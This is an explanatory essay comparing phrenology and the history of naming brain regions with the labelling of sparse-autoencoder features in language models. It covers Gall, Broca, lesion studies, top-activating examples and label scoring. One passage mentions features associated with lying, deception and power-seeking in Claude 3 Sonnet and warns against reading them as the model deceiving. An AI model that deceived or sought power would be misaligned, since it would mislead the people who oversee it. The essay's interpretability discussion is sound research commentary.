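# Phrenology, brain localization and the naming of features in language models

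## What it means to name a part after a mental capacity

Phrenologists in the early nineteenth century held that the mind consists of separate powers, that each power has its own organ in the brain, and that the shape of the skull shows how large each organ is. They took the names of the organs, such as "destructiveness", from ordinary talk about character. Scientists gave up reading skulls long ago, but they still name parts of the brain after mental categories such as language, fear or face recognition. Some of those names have lasted, though researchers have dropped, narrowed or replaced many others.

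Researchers who study large language models, the systems behind chatbots, have a similar practice. A model's inner workings come from training on text, not from code written by hand, and its engineers can read every number inside it without knowing what the numbers do. The field of mechanistic interpretability tries to find out, and Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025) describes it as inspired by neuroscience. Part of the work is picking out an item in the model's activity and giving it a short label, such as "Golden Gate Bridge". The history of naming brain parts may be a reason to distrust such labels. How good a reason it is depends first on what a person claims by giving a part such a name.

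### Faculties, and the objection that they explain nothing

A faculty is a mental power that someone posits to explain a kind of behaviour, and the name usually comes from the behaviour: people remember things, so they have a faculty of memory. One of the fullest accounts is Thomas Reid's *Essays on the Intellectual Powers of Man*, which first appeared in 1785 and which Jonathan Bennett put into modern English in 2006. Reid, a Scottish philosopher, starts from the thought that every operation implies a power to perform it, though a power can lie idle: a man who is sitting still has the power to walk. He keeps the word "faculty" for powers that are basic and natural to the mind, and calls the ones that people acquire by practice "habits". The intellectual powers on his list are

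- the powers of the external senses
- memory
- conception
- the power to analyse complex objects and to compound simple ones
- judging
- reasoning
- taste
- moral perception
- consciousness.

Reid did not think the list was complete, and he wrote that nothing caused more errors in the subject than classifications that people wrongly take to be complete. He had just rejected an older division of the intellect into apprehension, judgment and reasoning, because perceiving, remembering and being aware of one's own thinking did not fit any of them. He also complained that philosophers had overlooked the social operations of the mind, such as asking a question or making a promise.

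The standard objection to faculties is about a century older than Reid's book. In *An essay concerning human understanding* (1689), Locke accepted the word itself but objected that people had come to speak of faculties as "so many distinct agents in us", each with its own province, giving and obeying commands. If the will chooses and the understanding conceives, he argued, then it is just as proper to say that a singing faculty sings and a dancing faculty dances. He compared this to medicine, where people were satisfied with the answer that the digestive faculty digested the meat in our stomachs, which amounts to saying that "the ability to digest, digested". Locke accepted that minds and bodies have powers, since nothing can operate unless it is able to. But the person acts, not the ability, and naming the ability does not explain how the person does it.

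Molière had already mocked the same fault in *The Imaginary Invalid* (1673). The play ends with a mock examination in which a doctor asks a candidate why opium puts people to sleep. The candidate answers that it contains a sleep-inducing power, a *virtus dormitiva*, and the chorus applauds. Hutchison's *Dormitive virtues, scholastic qualities, and the new philosophies* traces the joke to the late medieval doctrine of qualities and to the objections Molière's contemporaries raised against it.

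The candidate's answer is bad, but it is slightly informative. It places the cause in the opium rather than, say, the patient's expectations, and a chemist could take it as a reason to look for an ingredient. But it doesn't explain how the ingredient works. Wilhelm Wundt, a founder of experimental psychology, described the general mistake as confusing classification with explanation.

Localization, the claim that a mental capacity depends on a particular part of the brain or network, partly answers the objection. "Memory depends on this part" can turn out false, because someone may lose the part and go on remembering, whereas "he remembers because he has a faculty of memory" cannot. Phrenology could be refuted in this way, whatever its other faults. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi define mechanistic interpretability as the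 practice of producing explanations of neural networks that are, among other things, causal and falsifiable. A label meets that standard only if it comes with a statement of what would happen if the part were missing or more active than usual.

### Three claims in one name

A researcher who calls a part of the brain "the face area" may be making any of three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

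The weakest claim is that the part is active when faces are in view. To support it, a researcher records the part's activity while showing the subject faces and many other things. This measures the part's selectivity, the degree to which it responds to one category and not to others.

A stronger claim is that the capacity to recognise faces depends on the part, so that damaging or artificially stimulating the part will change how well the person recognises them. Recordings alone cannot establish this. Goedecke, a blogger on software and AI, gives the example of a mind-reader who knows German. The mind-reader might find the structure of a German verb in the brain activity of someone who speaks no German, because the German is in the decoding method. Similarly, a sufficiently powerful probe, a small program trained to read information out of a model's activity, can extract nearly any concept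 "whether it's there or not". Goedecke adds that researchers know this, so they limit the power of their probes and raise or lower the pattern in question to see what the model does.

The third claim is that the category is the right one. Even if a part responds to faces and damage to it impairs face recognition, "face" may be the wrong word. The part may, for instance, distinguish between similar objects of any kind that the viewer knows well. Two researchers could agree on every recording and every case of damage and still disagree about the cognitive ontology, which is the list of mental categories that a science uses and the relations it assumes among them. Reid's objection to the old division of the intellect was about ontology in this sense, and he made it without referring to the brain.

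Category claims are at least as uncertain for networks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, defines a concept so that it need not match anything humans can readily name, but observes that most research deals with concepts humans readily understand. The names may also depend on who assigns them. In *Interactive Naming for Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2018), human annotators sorted an image network's activity into groups that seemed meaningful to them, and the paper allows that different annotators may arrive at different sets of concepts. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) likewise says that assigning meaning to single units is often subjective, although it also reports that a fair number of units resemble human categories.

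### How a dictionary feature gets its label

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token, every layer of the model holds a long list of numbers, its activity, with one number for each neuron. Single neurons are hard to label with one concept because many are active for several unrelated things. According to *Concept-Guided Interpretability via Neural Chunking* (2025), only a small fraction of neurons respond to a single concept. One explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model represents each concept as a direction, or particular mixture of many neurons, in the space of its activity. Under this hypothesis, the model fits in more concepts than it has neurons by using directions that are almost at right angles.

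Researchers can find such directions with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite the first model's activity as a sum of a few items from a large learned dictionary. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) built a version for Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet.

1. The researchers run the model on a large body of text and record the activity x at one layer, token by token.
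2. An encoder computes a strength for each dictionary item i. It takes a weighted sum of the numbers in x, adds a constant, and replaces any negative result with zero: fᵢ(x) = max(0, wᵢ · x + cᵢ).
3. A decoder rebuilds the activity. Each item has its own direction dᵢ, and the decoder adds up the directions in proportion to their strengths: x̂ = b + Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ.
4. Training adjusts all the weights and constants to make the average of ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖ as small as possible.

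The first term in the last step measures how far the rebuilt activity is from the original. The second penalizes every item in use, so minimizing the total favors using few items at a time, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Each item in the finished dictionary is a dictionary feature, a direction that is present on some inputs and absent on most.

Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries on the middle layer of the model, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average fewer than 300 features were active at a given token, and together they left up to 35% of the variance in the model's activity unexplained. In the largest dictionary, about 65% of the features were "dead", meaning they were never active over a sample of ten million tokens. The researchers chose the dictionary sizes in advance, so the number of features is not a count of the concepts in the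 model.

This procedure does not refer to bridges, lies or any other subject, and it gives each feature a serial number but no name. To name a feature, a researcher collects its top-activating examples, the inputs on which it is most active, and writes a short phrase describing what they have in common. For feature 31,164,353 of the largest dictionary, these examples were passages that mention the Golden Gate Bridge. Language models now write some of these descriptions too. *LaVCa* (2025) describes how they produce open-ended descriptions of artificial neurons, where earlier methods were limited to a fixed set of concepts, and applies the approach to voxels, the small cubes into which a scanner divides the brain.

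Besides reading examples, Templeton and colleagues set out to establish that the concept named by a label is present whenever the feature is active, and that intervening on the feature changes the model's behaviour in a relevant way. These correspond roughly to the claims about response and dependence. To test the first, they had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well about a thousand activations of each of four features matched the proposed description. Strong activations matched very well, but weaker ones matched less closely. For example, the bridge feature was slightly active on other San Francisco landmarks, and a feature for transit infrastructure was slightly active on instructions about which holes to use when assembling parts. The team had picked the four features because their meanings seemed straightforward, so the scores are weak evidence about the average feature.

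They also had more trouble with the converse question of whether the feature is active whenever the concept is present. There is therefore better evidence that the text is about the bridge when this feature is strongly active than that the feature is active when the text is about the bridge. A two-word label does not distinguish these two claims.

### Content labels and capacity labels

"Golden Gate Bridge" is a content label because it describes what the inputs are about. "Deceiving" would be a capacity label because it describes something the system does or is disposed to do. The two kinds of label can look alike, and the same top-activating examples may suggest either. If a feature is most active on stories about liars, one annotator may write "text about deception" and another may write "deception", which a reader can easily take to mean that the model is deceiving someone.

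Templeton and colleagues found features connected with lying, deception and power-seeking, but they warned against reading too much into them, since knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different things. Examples alone can't show which of these a feature reflects, because some of the features they found are active both on instances of a thing and on discussion of it. One is active on code with security flaws and also on abstract discussion of security flaws. An annotator who sees that feature active cannot tell from that alone whether the model is writing flawed code or reading an essay about it.

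Someone who gives a feature a content label is mainly claiming that it responds to certain inputs, and is also choosing a category for those inputs. A capacity label adds the claim that the capacity depends on the feature, so testing it requires an experiment that changes the feature and observes what the model then does. Nearly all of phrenology's names for faculties were capacity labels.

### The argument from precedent

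The warning that people draw from the history of the brain can be put in three premises and a conclusion.

1. Researchers named parts of the brain with everyday mental categories.
2. They later had to revise many of those names.
3. Researchers now make feature labels in a similar way.
4. So people should expect many feature labels to need revision.

This is an inference from a track record. It is no reason to reject a particular well-supported label, and it does not imply that the features are unreal. A label may also need only a small revision. If "deceiving" were narrowed to "text about deception", researchers would drop the claim about dependence but keep the claim about response. The third premise is the easiest to dispute, because a researcher can record and alter everything inside a network, which nobody can do with a living brain.

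Published comparisons between networks and brains draw on single-neuron research and brain imaging more than on phrenology. *Concept-Guided Interpretability via Neural Chunking* traces the earliest interpretability work to "grandmother cells", hypothetical neurons that respond to one familiar person, and to "Jennifer Aniston neurons", real ones that responded to pictures of the actress. *ConceptTracer* (2026) links the search for single-concept neurons in networks to the same idea. *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), an AI Frontiers commentary that considers mechanistic interpretability a failure, discusses Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's hope for an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years.

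Single-neuron research is a more favourable precedent for naming features than phrenology. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) compares studying network units to recording from individual brain cells, and points to close matches between image models and the visual cortex, including detectors for colour contrast and for edges at a given angle. These labels describe content, in this case simple visual properties. Phrenologists named dispositions of character, so their record is much more relevant to labels such as "deceiving" than to labels such as "Golden Gate Bridge".

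## Naming from collected examples: skulls and top-activating texts

Phrenology grew out of the work of Franz Joseph Gall, a German physician who was lecturing in Vienna on the organs of the brain by 1796. As a boy he first noticed that the schoolmates who memorized most easily had large, prominent eyes, and he saw the same pattern among his fellow students at university. According to Young's *Mind, Brain and Adaptation in the Nineteenth Century*, Gall could not believe this was an accident. He reasoned that if memory had an outward sign, other talents might too, so he began to study the head of anyone with a marked quality of any kind. His medical teachers had taught him the functions of the muscles and viscera but nothing about the parts of the brain, and he concluded that heads differ in shape because the brains inside them do. He placed the organ of verbal memory in the frontal lobes,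 directly behind the eyes. According to W. W. Norton's *Franz Josef Gall*, an enlarged organ there would push the eyes forward.

### Gall's procedure

Gall went on to look for other organs in much the same way:

1. Pick out people or animals in whom some trait is unusually strong.
2. Compare their heads and look for a bulge that they share.
3. Infer that a large organ of the brain lies beneath the bulge.
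4. Name the organ after the trait.

The third step depends on Gall's openly stated assumption that in most cases the skull has the same shape as the brain. At first he had little anatomical evidence for this. According to his assistant Johann Spurzheim, whom Young quotes, Gall had "not yet begun to examine the structure of the brain" by 1800.

Gall's *Sur les fonctions du cerveau* (1822–1825) gives his account of how he discovered the organs. For the organ of fighting, he invited coachmen, errand-runners and other working men to his house, gave them money, wine and beer, and asked them to describe one another's characters. They talked mostly about who started fights, and they despised the peaceful men as cowards. Gall lined up the brawlers on one side and the peaceful men on the other, examined their heads, and found that the brawlers' were much wider just behind the ears. He repeated this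 with only the bravest and the most cowardly and found the same thing. Afterwards he looked for further cases: a man who fought bulls and boars in Vienna's animal-baiting arena, students whom several universities had expelled for duelling, quarrelsome schoolboys, and a general with a reputation for loving battle. He also found that the poet Alxinger, whose timidity was a standing joke, had a skull that was flat behind the ears.

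This is better work than phrenology's reputation would suggest, because Gall had a comparison group. But he knew which group each man belonged to when he examined the man's head. His second session left out everyone of middling courage, and the new cases were again people he had picked for being famously brave or famously timid. He never reports how many brave men had narrow heads.

### The organ of murder

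Gall's idea of the organ that later phrenologists called "destructiveness" began with animal skulls. In the 1835 English translation of his work, *On the Functions of the Brain and of Each of Its Parts*, the chapter on this organ is titled "Carnivorous Instinct; Disposition to Murder". Gall set skulls on a table and imagined a vertical line rising from the opening of the ear. In plant-eating animals, only a small part of the brain lay behind the line. In most meat-eaters, the line passed through the middle of the brain or left a large part behind it, and the skull usually bulged most just above the ear. For a long time, Gall used these differences only to show students how to recognise a meat-eater's skull when the teeth were missing.

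Then someone sent Gall the skull of a man who had murdered a parent, and soon afterwards he received the skull of a highwayman who had killed several people. He compared the two side by side. They differed in most respects, but both had a strong bulge just above the opening of the ear, and Gall found the same bulge on a few other skulls in his collection. He thought this could not be chance, and he connected the bulge with what he had seen in the meat-eaters. He wrote that the idea revolted him, but that he knew no law except the truth.

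When Gall made the discovery, his human evidence was two murderers and "a few other skulls". He does not record whose those other skulls were, and they would be evidence against his claim if their owners had never hurt anyone. He also needed to know how common the bulge is among people.

Gall then collected the skulls of cats and dogs, noting how keenly each animal had hunted, and found that good mousers had a larger bulge than cats that lived on kitchen scraps. He told doubters to collect a dozen dogs' skulls themselves and find out each dog's inclinations, and promised that this would convert them. For humans he relied heavily on stories: an apothecary's assistant who so enjoyed killing that he became an executioner, a rich Dutchman who paid butchers to let him fell the oxen, and a clergyman who became an army chaplain in order to see more men die. These stories are evidence that some people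 enjoy killing, but Gall doesn't describe the people's heads, so the stories don't connect the enjoyment with a place on the head.

Gall found explanations for exceptions. Herons, storks and gulls eat animals but have no bulge above the ear. Gall answered that the opening of the ear sits further back in these birds, so the organ lies behind the eye sockets. He also argued that a person with a large organ of murder might never harm anyone, because he could master the inclination or turn it to some harmless use. In Gall's account, a soldier with a small organ of courage might fight well because drink, martial music or the hope of distinction had roused it, and a brave man might run away after calculating that the enemy was too strong.

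None of these replies is absurd, and some are probably true of people. But together they let Gall explain mismatches in either direction between the size of an organ and a person's behaviour. Young judged that Gall's method encouraged him to form hypotheses and find observations that supported them, but gave him no way to show that a hypothesis was false.

### Powers for particular subjects

Gall's predecessors came closer than he did to giving each traditional power of the mind its own place in the brain, though many people suppose that he took those powers and gave each one a bump. Medieval writers usually put sensation and imagination in the front cavities of the brain, reason in the middle ones and memory at the back. As late as 1784 the physiologist Prochaska thought it probable that understanding, will, imagination and memory each had an organ, though he admitted that nobody knew where.

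Gall thought powers such as memory and judgement were useless for his purpose. Nearly everyone has them, he argued, so they cannot explain why one person is a musician and another a mechanic, or why a species behaves as it does. In a passage that Young quotes, he compared them to weight and extension. All bodies have both, so a naturalist who knows only that a metal has weight and extension cannot tell whether it is gold or copper. Gall accepted that the philosophers' words for these powers meant something, but only as abstractions.

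The philosopher Jerry Fodor gave the contrast its usual names in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983). A horizontal faculty does one kind of mental work on any subject matter, while a vertical faculty does all the mental work that one subject requires. If memory is horizontal, the same power retains tunes, faces and street plans, so a person who is good at remembering one should tend to be good at remembering the others. If Gall was right, musical talent has its own memory and its own judgement, and "memory" is a general word for something that all the talents do. His list therefore has separate entries for the memory of words, of people and of places, and none for memory in general. Most of the powers on Reid's list, such as judging and reasoning, are horizontal. Fodor rejected Gall's claims about skulls but took the vertical idea seriously, and his own theory treats perception and language as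 the work of specialised systems.

A modern reader can therefore reject all of Gall's locations and still think he improved the list of categories. Young notes that several of Gall's functions, including verbal memory, the sense of place, numerical ability and maternal behaviour, came back as subjects of later brain research. He adds that a detailed comparison of the old and new functions would be little more than an elaborate pun, because the words have changed meaning.

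### Spurzheim's new names

Gall's way of collecting cases left him with awkward names, which implied that nature had given everyone an organ for murder and an organ for theft. He explained in *Sur les fonctions du cerveau* that an overactive organ causes far more striking actions than one working normally, so he had first observed almost all the organs in a state of excess and had to infer their original purpose little by little. He had already done this for the organ behind the ears, which he called the organ of courage in his early lectures and, by the time of the book, the instinct to defend oneself and one's property.

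Spurzheim, who introduced the word "phrenology", made this kind of revision systematically. He renamed murder destructiveness and theft acquisitiveness, so that killing and stealing became abuses of powers that everyone needs. He also lengthened the list from Gall's 27 organs to 35 (Hektoen International, 2021). Fossati's *Manuel pratique de phrénologie*, a French handbook based on Gall, Spurzheim and other phrenologists, has a similar list of 35, which includes destructiveness and secretiveness as well as hope and order, for which Gall had no organ.

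Spurzheim's names are more sensible, but he had no better evidence for them. The organ of destructiveness was in the same place as the organ of murder, and the argument for putting it there still depended on striking individuals and the shapes of their heads. The new name simply covered more behavior. A man with a large organ who has never killed anyone is an awkward case if the organ is for murder, but much less so if it is for destructiveness, because he has surely broken or cut down something. A broader name has fewer counterexamples, so it can look like an improvement for that reason alone.

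Gall and Spurzheim also disagreed about what the organs were for, and their dispute over fear shows that their method could do little to settle such questions. Spurzheim thought that fear came from the organ of caution. Gall traced cowardice to a weak organ of courage, and wrote that his nephew was both extremely incautious and the greatest coward imaginable. He also recalled meeting a furious ox on a narrow path and having the courage to throw a stone at its forehead even though he was afraid. A third writer, Demangeon, thought both men were wrong and proposed a general instinct of self-preservation. He also argued that an organ of murder was superfluous if the organ of fighting could explain cruelty. They mostly argued from anecdotes about character, which all three could interpret in their own way.

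Other scientists soon attacked phrenology with experiments, most famously Pierre Flourens, who removed parts of animals' brains. No one tested the claim about skulls on a large sample until much later. In *An empirical, 21st century evaluation of phrenology* (2018), Parker Jones, Alfaro-Almagro and Jbabdi used MRI scans of nearly 6,000 people from UK Biobank, a large British health study, to measure the curvature of the head at every point on its surface. They chose questions about the participants' lives that matched Gall's faculties as closely as possible, and looked for places on the head where curvature correlated with the answers. They found no statistically significant relation for any faculty they tested, and concluded that an accurate phrenological bust would be blank.

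Answers about lifestyle are crude measures of traits like destructiveness, and a health study probably includes few robbers. But Gall held that the strength of a faculty varies with the size of its organ in everyone, so a sample this large should have shown at least some weak correlations if he had been right. He most likely found so many confirmations because he chose the cases and knew what he was looking for. The test doesn't show whether his categories were good, since a real talent might have no effect on the shape of the head.

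### From top-activating examples to a label

A researcher who labels a dictionary feature from its top-activating examples also begins with extreme cases, but works in the opposite direction. Gall started with a trait and searched for a part of the brain to match it. The researcher starts with a feature and its exact activity on every token, then searches for a trait that the strongest examples share. Gall could be wrong that there was any organ under the bulge, while the researcher's main risk at this stage is giving the feature the wrong label.

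That risk is considerable, because any small set of texts has many things in common. Twenty passages that mention the Golden Gate Bridge also mention a bridge, a landmark and something in California, and probably most come from travel writing. Gall recruited his brawlers from the same trades in the same city, so they too had more in common than quarrelsomeness.

Bolukbasi, Pearce, Yuan and colleagues demonstrated the problem in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021). They ran sentences from several datasets, including encyclopedia articles and questions from a public website, through BERT, an early language model from Google. For each dataset, they collected the sentences that most activated a given neuron. The top sentences from one dataset often had an obvious theme that would have made a convincing label, but the same neuron's top sentences from another dataset had a different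 theme. One cause was that each dataset covers only a narrow range of the sentences people could write, so the similarities among its top sentences come as much from the dataset as from the neuron. The effect also appeared for directions made up of many neurons.

The study predates the training of sparse autoencoders on language models, and it does not show how often a dictionary feature would mislead in this way. A large and varied body of text makes the mistake less likely, but it can still happen because the label comes from the top-activating examples. For instance, an annotator who read only the strongest examples of the Golden Gate Bridge feature would miss its weak activity on other San Francisco landmarks.

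### Scoring a label

Sparse autoencoders usually produce between a hundred thousand and ten million features per model, according to McCann (2026) in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*. That is too many for people to read examples of each one, so researchers give a feature's top-activating examples to a language model and ask it for a short description. They also need an automatic way to grade the descriptions, because there are too many to check by hand.

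Bills, Cammarata, Mossing and colleagues introduced one at OpenAI in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023). One language model wrote an explanation of a neuron in GPT-2, an older and smaller model. A second step then asked for a prediction, from the explanation alone, of how active the neuron would be at each token of some further text. The score measured how closely the predictions followed the neuron's real activity. A simpler method, known as detection, asks only for a yes or a no:

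1. Take texts that the writer of the label has not seen, some on which the feature is active and some on which it is not.
2. Show a language model, acting as judge, the label and one text at a time, and ask whether the feature is active on it.
3. Compare the answers with the feature's real activity and compute a score, such as the share of correct answers.

In detection scoring, a label that fits every top example can still score poorly, because the judge may wrongly predict that the feature is active on other texts. Gall had no comparable test. He would have needed to examine the heads of strangers, write down which of them he expected to be brawlers, and only then ask their friends. His coachmen and cowards were a comparison group, but he had already used them to help find the bulge, so they could not serve as an independent test.

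The difficulty of the test depends on which silent texts it includes. Suppose a feature is active only on texts about the Golden Gate Bridge and someone labels it "bridges". Most randomly chosen texts don't mention a bridge, so the judge will rarely make a mistake, and the label will score nearly as well as the right one. The overly broad label is hard to rule out for the same reason that "destructiveness" was safer than "murder". McCann credits Ma and colleagues (2025) with identifying this bias and proposing that the test include silent texts that closely resemble the active ones. For the bridge feature, these might be passages about the Brooklyn Bridge.

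A related problem arises if the active texts are again among those that activate the feature most strongly, because the score then measures the label on the same kind of example that suggested it. To learn what the feature's ordinary activity means, a researcher has to draw texts from the whole range of activations, including weak ones.

Huang, Geiger, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues tested explanations of this kind more strictly in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023). They took the explanations of GPT-2 neurons that GPT-4 had written for the OpenAI project and treated each as a claim that the neuron is active on all inputs that fit the description and on no others. Even the explanations given the highest confidence made many errors. The team also intervened on the neurons and found little or no evidence that they affected the model's behaviour as the descriptions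 implied. The study covered single neurons, so it is weaker evidence about dictionary features. Even so, an explanation's good score for predicting activity does not establish that the model's behaviour depends on that activity in the way the explanation implies.

### Many features under one label

A label might pass all these tests and still apply equally well to a hundred other features. McCann calls this descriptive collision and measures how common it is by counting the features with identical labels in a published set. The set comes from *Sparse feature circuits* (2025), in which Marks, Rager, Michaud and colleagues labelled features by hand in two small language models, Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M.

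| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Labelled features | 722 |
| Different labels | 235 |
| Features that share their label with at least one other | 593 (82.1%) |
| Features whose label covers ten or more features | 291 (40.3%) |
| Features labelled "plural nouns" | 101 |
| Average length of a label | about 3 words |

More than half of the 235 labels each apply to only one feature. The repetition is concentrated in a few labels, and the ten most common cover 38.9% of all the features.

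McCann also expresses the loss in bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. Picking out one feature among 722 takes log₂ 722, or about 9.5 bits. If n features share a label, someone who knows the label still needs log₂ n bits to find the right one. That is zero for a unique label and about 6.7 for "plural nouns". Averaged over all the features, 2.85 bits remain, which is roughly equivalent to choosing among seven features. The label therefore supplies about 70% of the information required.

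The features called "plural nouns" differ from one another. They are spread over 18 layers and four kinds of component in the two models, and the annotators' notes distinguish some of them. One is active in algebra, another in scientific contexts, and another on plural nouns in several languages. Of the 70 features in the whole set that have such notes, 39 have one with a qualification such as "mostly" or "except". The annotators evidently knew more about the features than they could fit in a three-word label.

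Detection scoring cannot reveal the problem, because it grades each feature separately. Two features that have the same label and are active on the same test texts must receive the same score. McCann proposes testing the label of a feature f against its closest neighbours, the k other features whose activity overlaps most with it. For each neighbour g, the judge is given pairs of texts, one on which only f is active and one on which only g is active, and chooses the text that better fits the label of f. If the label describes both features equally well, the judge will choose correctly for about half of the pairs, no better than guessing. With eight neighbours and four pairs for each, the test takes about 32 times as much computation as a single detection score. McCann did not run it.

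Gall could hardly have met this difficulty on such a scale, because he admitted an organ only when he had a trait to assign to it. Demangeon's complaint that the organ of murder duplicated the organ of fighting is about the closest phrenology came. A sparse autoencoder produces millions of features before anyone has named one, and there are not nearly enough three-word phrases in common use to give each a different name.

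The figures need some caution. They come from one preprint by an independent researcher, and its counts don't quite add up. It gives 470 features for one model and 277 for the other and mentions a single duplicate, which would leave 746, not 722. More importantly, Marks and colleagues built much of their set around grammatical agreement, the matching of singular and plural subjects with their verbs. The fifteen most common labels, which cover 326 of the features, all concern singular and plural forms or words such as "he" and "she". Features that researchers pick for their role in handling plurals will naturally tend to have "plural" in their labels. Features in a random sample from the same dictionaries might share labels much less often.

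Some collisions are legitimate. A model may carry the information that a noun is plural through many layers, and the same content label is then correct in each. McCann allows for this but gives no estimate of how common it is. The collision matters when someone writes that a model uses "the plural-noun feature" to choose a verb, because the phrase does not identify which feature is meant.

People wrote all the labels in this set and could see the features' full activity. McCann did not measure collisions among labels written by language models, but expects them to be at least as common, since the models see fewer examples and their scoring does not penalise general descriptions. That is plausible, though a language model can also write a longer and more specific description when asked.

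## Naming from damage and stimulation

Testing whether a capacity depends on a part requires altering the part and seeing what changes. Physiologists were doing this to animals' brains while Gall was alive, and their first results counted against his theory.

### Pigeons, a hospital patient and dogs

In the 1820s the French physiologist Pierre Flourens removed parts of the brains of pigeons, hens and other animals and watched how the survivors behaved. A bird without a cerebellum still tried to walk and fly but could not coordinate its movements. A bird without its cerebral lobes stood still, flew only when Flourens threw it into the air, and ate only when he put food in its beak. He reported that when he sliced the lobes away gradually, perception, memory and will weakened together wherever he began cutting, and that a bird that recovered one recovered the others. He concluded that the cerebrum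 works as a single organ.

Gall reasonably objected that each of Flourens's cuts went through many organs at once, so all the powers failed together. Flourens was also looking for general powers such as will, and would probably not have noticed if a pigeon had lost only one narrow talent. An experimenter who removes tissue can discover only the loss of capacities they think to test.

Doctors also drew evidence from patients with brain injuries. In 1861 Ernest Auburtin described to the Anthropological Society of Paris a man named Cullerier, who had shot himself in the forehead, exposing part of his brain. According to *From Phineas Gage and Monsieur Leborgne to H.M.*, Auburtin used the case to test the view, held by Gall and by Auburtin's father-in-law, that speech depends on the frontal lobes. He pressed a blade lightly against the wound while Cullerier was talking. Cullerier's speech stopped,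 then returned when the pressure ended.

The surgeon Paul Broca had just returned from that meeting when a patient called Leborgne arrived on his ward with gangrene in one leg. Leborgne had suddenly lost his speech at 30 and had lived in the Bicêtre hospital for the 21 years since. He answered nearly every question with the syllable "tan", although he seemed to understand what people said. He soon died, and Broca found damage in his left frontal lobe. As he collected more patients with similar losses, Broca placed the capacity for articulate speech at the back of the lowest fold of that lobe.

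Leborgne was a poor subject for such an exact claim. He had also become paralysed on his right side and spent his last seven years in bed, so his disease had probably spread a long way since he lost his speech. *The Long View of Language Localization* points out that theories of brain and mind have often depended on single cases, some of which became famous for unusually pure or severe symptoms. Gall chose his cases for much the same reason, although Broca could examine the brain directly.

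In 1870 two German doctors, Gustav Fritsch and Eduard Hitzig, exposed the cortex, the outer layer of the brain, in dogs and stimulated it with a weak electric current. At certain spots toward the front, the current made muscles on the opposite side of the body contract, and different spots moved the neck, foreleg and hind leg. They then removed the foreleg spot in two dogs. Both dogs could still walk, but they put the affected paw down badly and did not correct it when someone placed it in an odd position.

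Stimulation alone would have suggested that the spot moves the leg. After seeing the dogs walk without that spot, Fritsch and Hitzig thought the animals had lost some awareness of where the leg was. The name "motor cortex" has lasted, but researchers disagree considerably about what the area contributes. Early surgical methods made this harder to determine. *A robust role for motor cortex* explains that cutting or sucking out tissue can also destroy nerve fibres that only pass through it, which may break a connection between two other areas.

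In 1874 the English neurologist John Hughlings Jackson objected more generally that locating the damage that destroys speech is not the same as locating speech. He had noticed that patients who could not put a sentence together might still swear, or say "no" when something upset them. Leborgne, too, had cursed when people failed to understand him. The damage had taken away one use of words and spared another, so "speech" was too broad a name for what was missing. The psychologist Richard Gregory later illustrated the objection with a radio. If removing a resistor makes the radio howl, it does not follow that the resistor's job was to suppress howling.

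### Patterns of loss

Karl Lashley, an American psychologist, spent much of the 1920s removing pieces of rats' cortex and testing the animals in mazes. In *Brain Mechanisms and Intelligence* (1929) he reported, as Flourens had, that the amount of tissue removed mattered but its location made little difference. Rats made more errors the more cortex they had lost, especially in difficult mazes.

Lashley's critics answered that a rat can find its way by sight, smell, touch or the feel of its own movements. If each of these depends on a different region, a small lesion will remove one and a large lesion will remove several, so errors will rise with the size of the damage wherever it is, even though every region is specialized. Lashley's result described maze running accurately, but maze running depends on several capacities. Lashley himself found that rats lost the ability to tell visual patterns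 apart only after damage to the back of the cortex.

A more informative design uses two tasks and two patients. In 1953 a surgeon removed tissue from the inner temporal lobes of Henry Molaison, long known as H.M. Afterwards Molaison could repeat a string of digits about as well as other people but formed almost no lasting memories of events. In 1969 Elizabeth Warrington and Tim Shallice described K.F., who could reliably repeat only one or two items but learned and remembered new material normally. Neuropsychologists call such a pair of opposite results a double dissociation.

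One patient's pattern might reflect only the difficulty of the tasks, but the two patterns together rule out any account with a single resource of which more is always better. Suppose that both tasks draw on one resource, r, and that damage reduces it. A person can repeat digits if r ≥ a, and can form lasting memories if r ≥ b. If lasting memory is the more demanding task, then b > a, and a moderate loss would explain Molaison's result by leaving him with a ≤ r < b. But K.F. would need both r < a and r ≥ b, which is impossible when b > a.

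Opposite memory impairments in different patients do not establish that the brain has one part for short-term memory and another for long-term memory. David Plaut showed why in *Double dissociation without modularity* (1995) by damaging a small artificial network that he and Shallice had trained to get from written words to their meanings. Damage to one set of connections impaired abstract words more than concrete ones, and severe damage to another set did the reverse. Yet neither set was devoted to one kind of word. The first produced a rough version of the meaning and the second cleaned it up, and concrete words relied more on the cleaning. Naming each set after the words most impaired by damaging it would have misdescribed what the set did, even though those words did depend on it.

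### What "Broca's area" names now

Broca's conclusion had opponents early on. According to *An Atypical Presentation of Motor Aphasia*, the neurologist Pierre Marie denied that the left frontal fold had any role in producing speech and attributed the disorder to damage further back and deeper in the brain. Joseph Jules Dejerine defended Broca but agreed that other structures contributed.

Broca had kept his patients' brains whole, so Nina Dronkers and colleagues were able to scan two of them with MRI, Leborgne's and that of another patient, Lelong, and publish the results in 2007. In both, the damage went much deeper than the surface injury Broca had described, reaching the long bundle of fibres that connects the frontal lobe with regions further back. The place Broca identified also differed somewhat from what is now called Broca's area. In 1978 the neurologist Jay Mohr and colleagues had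 already reported that patients with damage confined to Broca's area usually recovered from their initial difficulty, while the lasting disorder called Broca's aphasia followed larger injuries.

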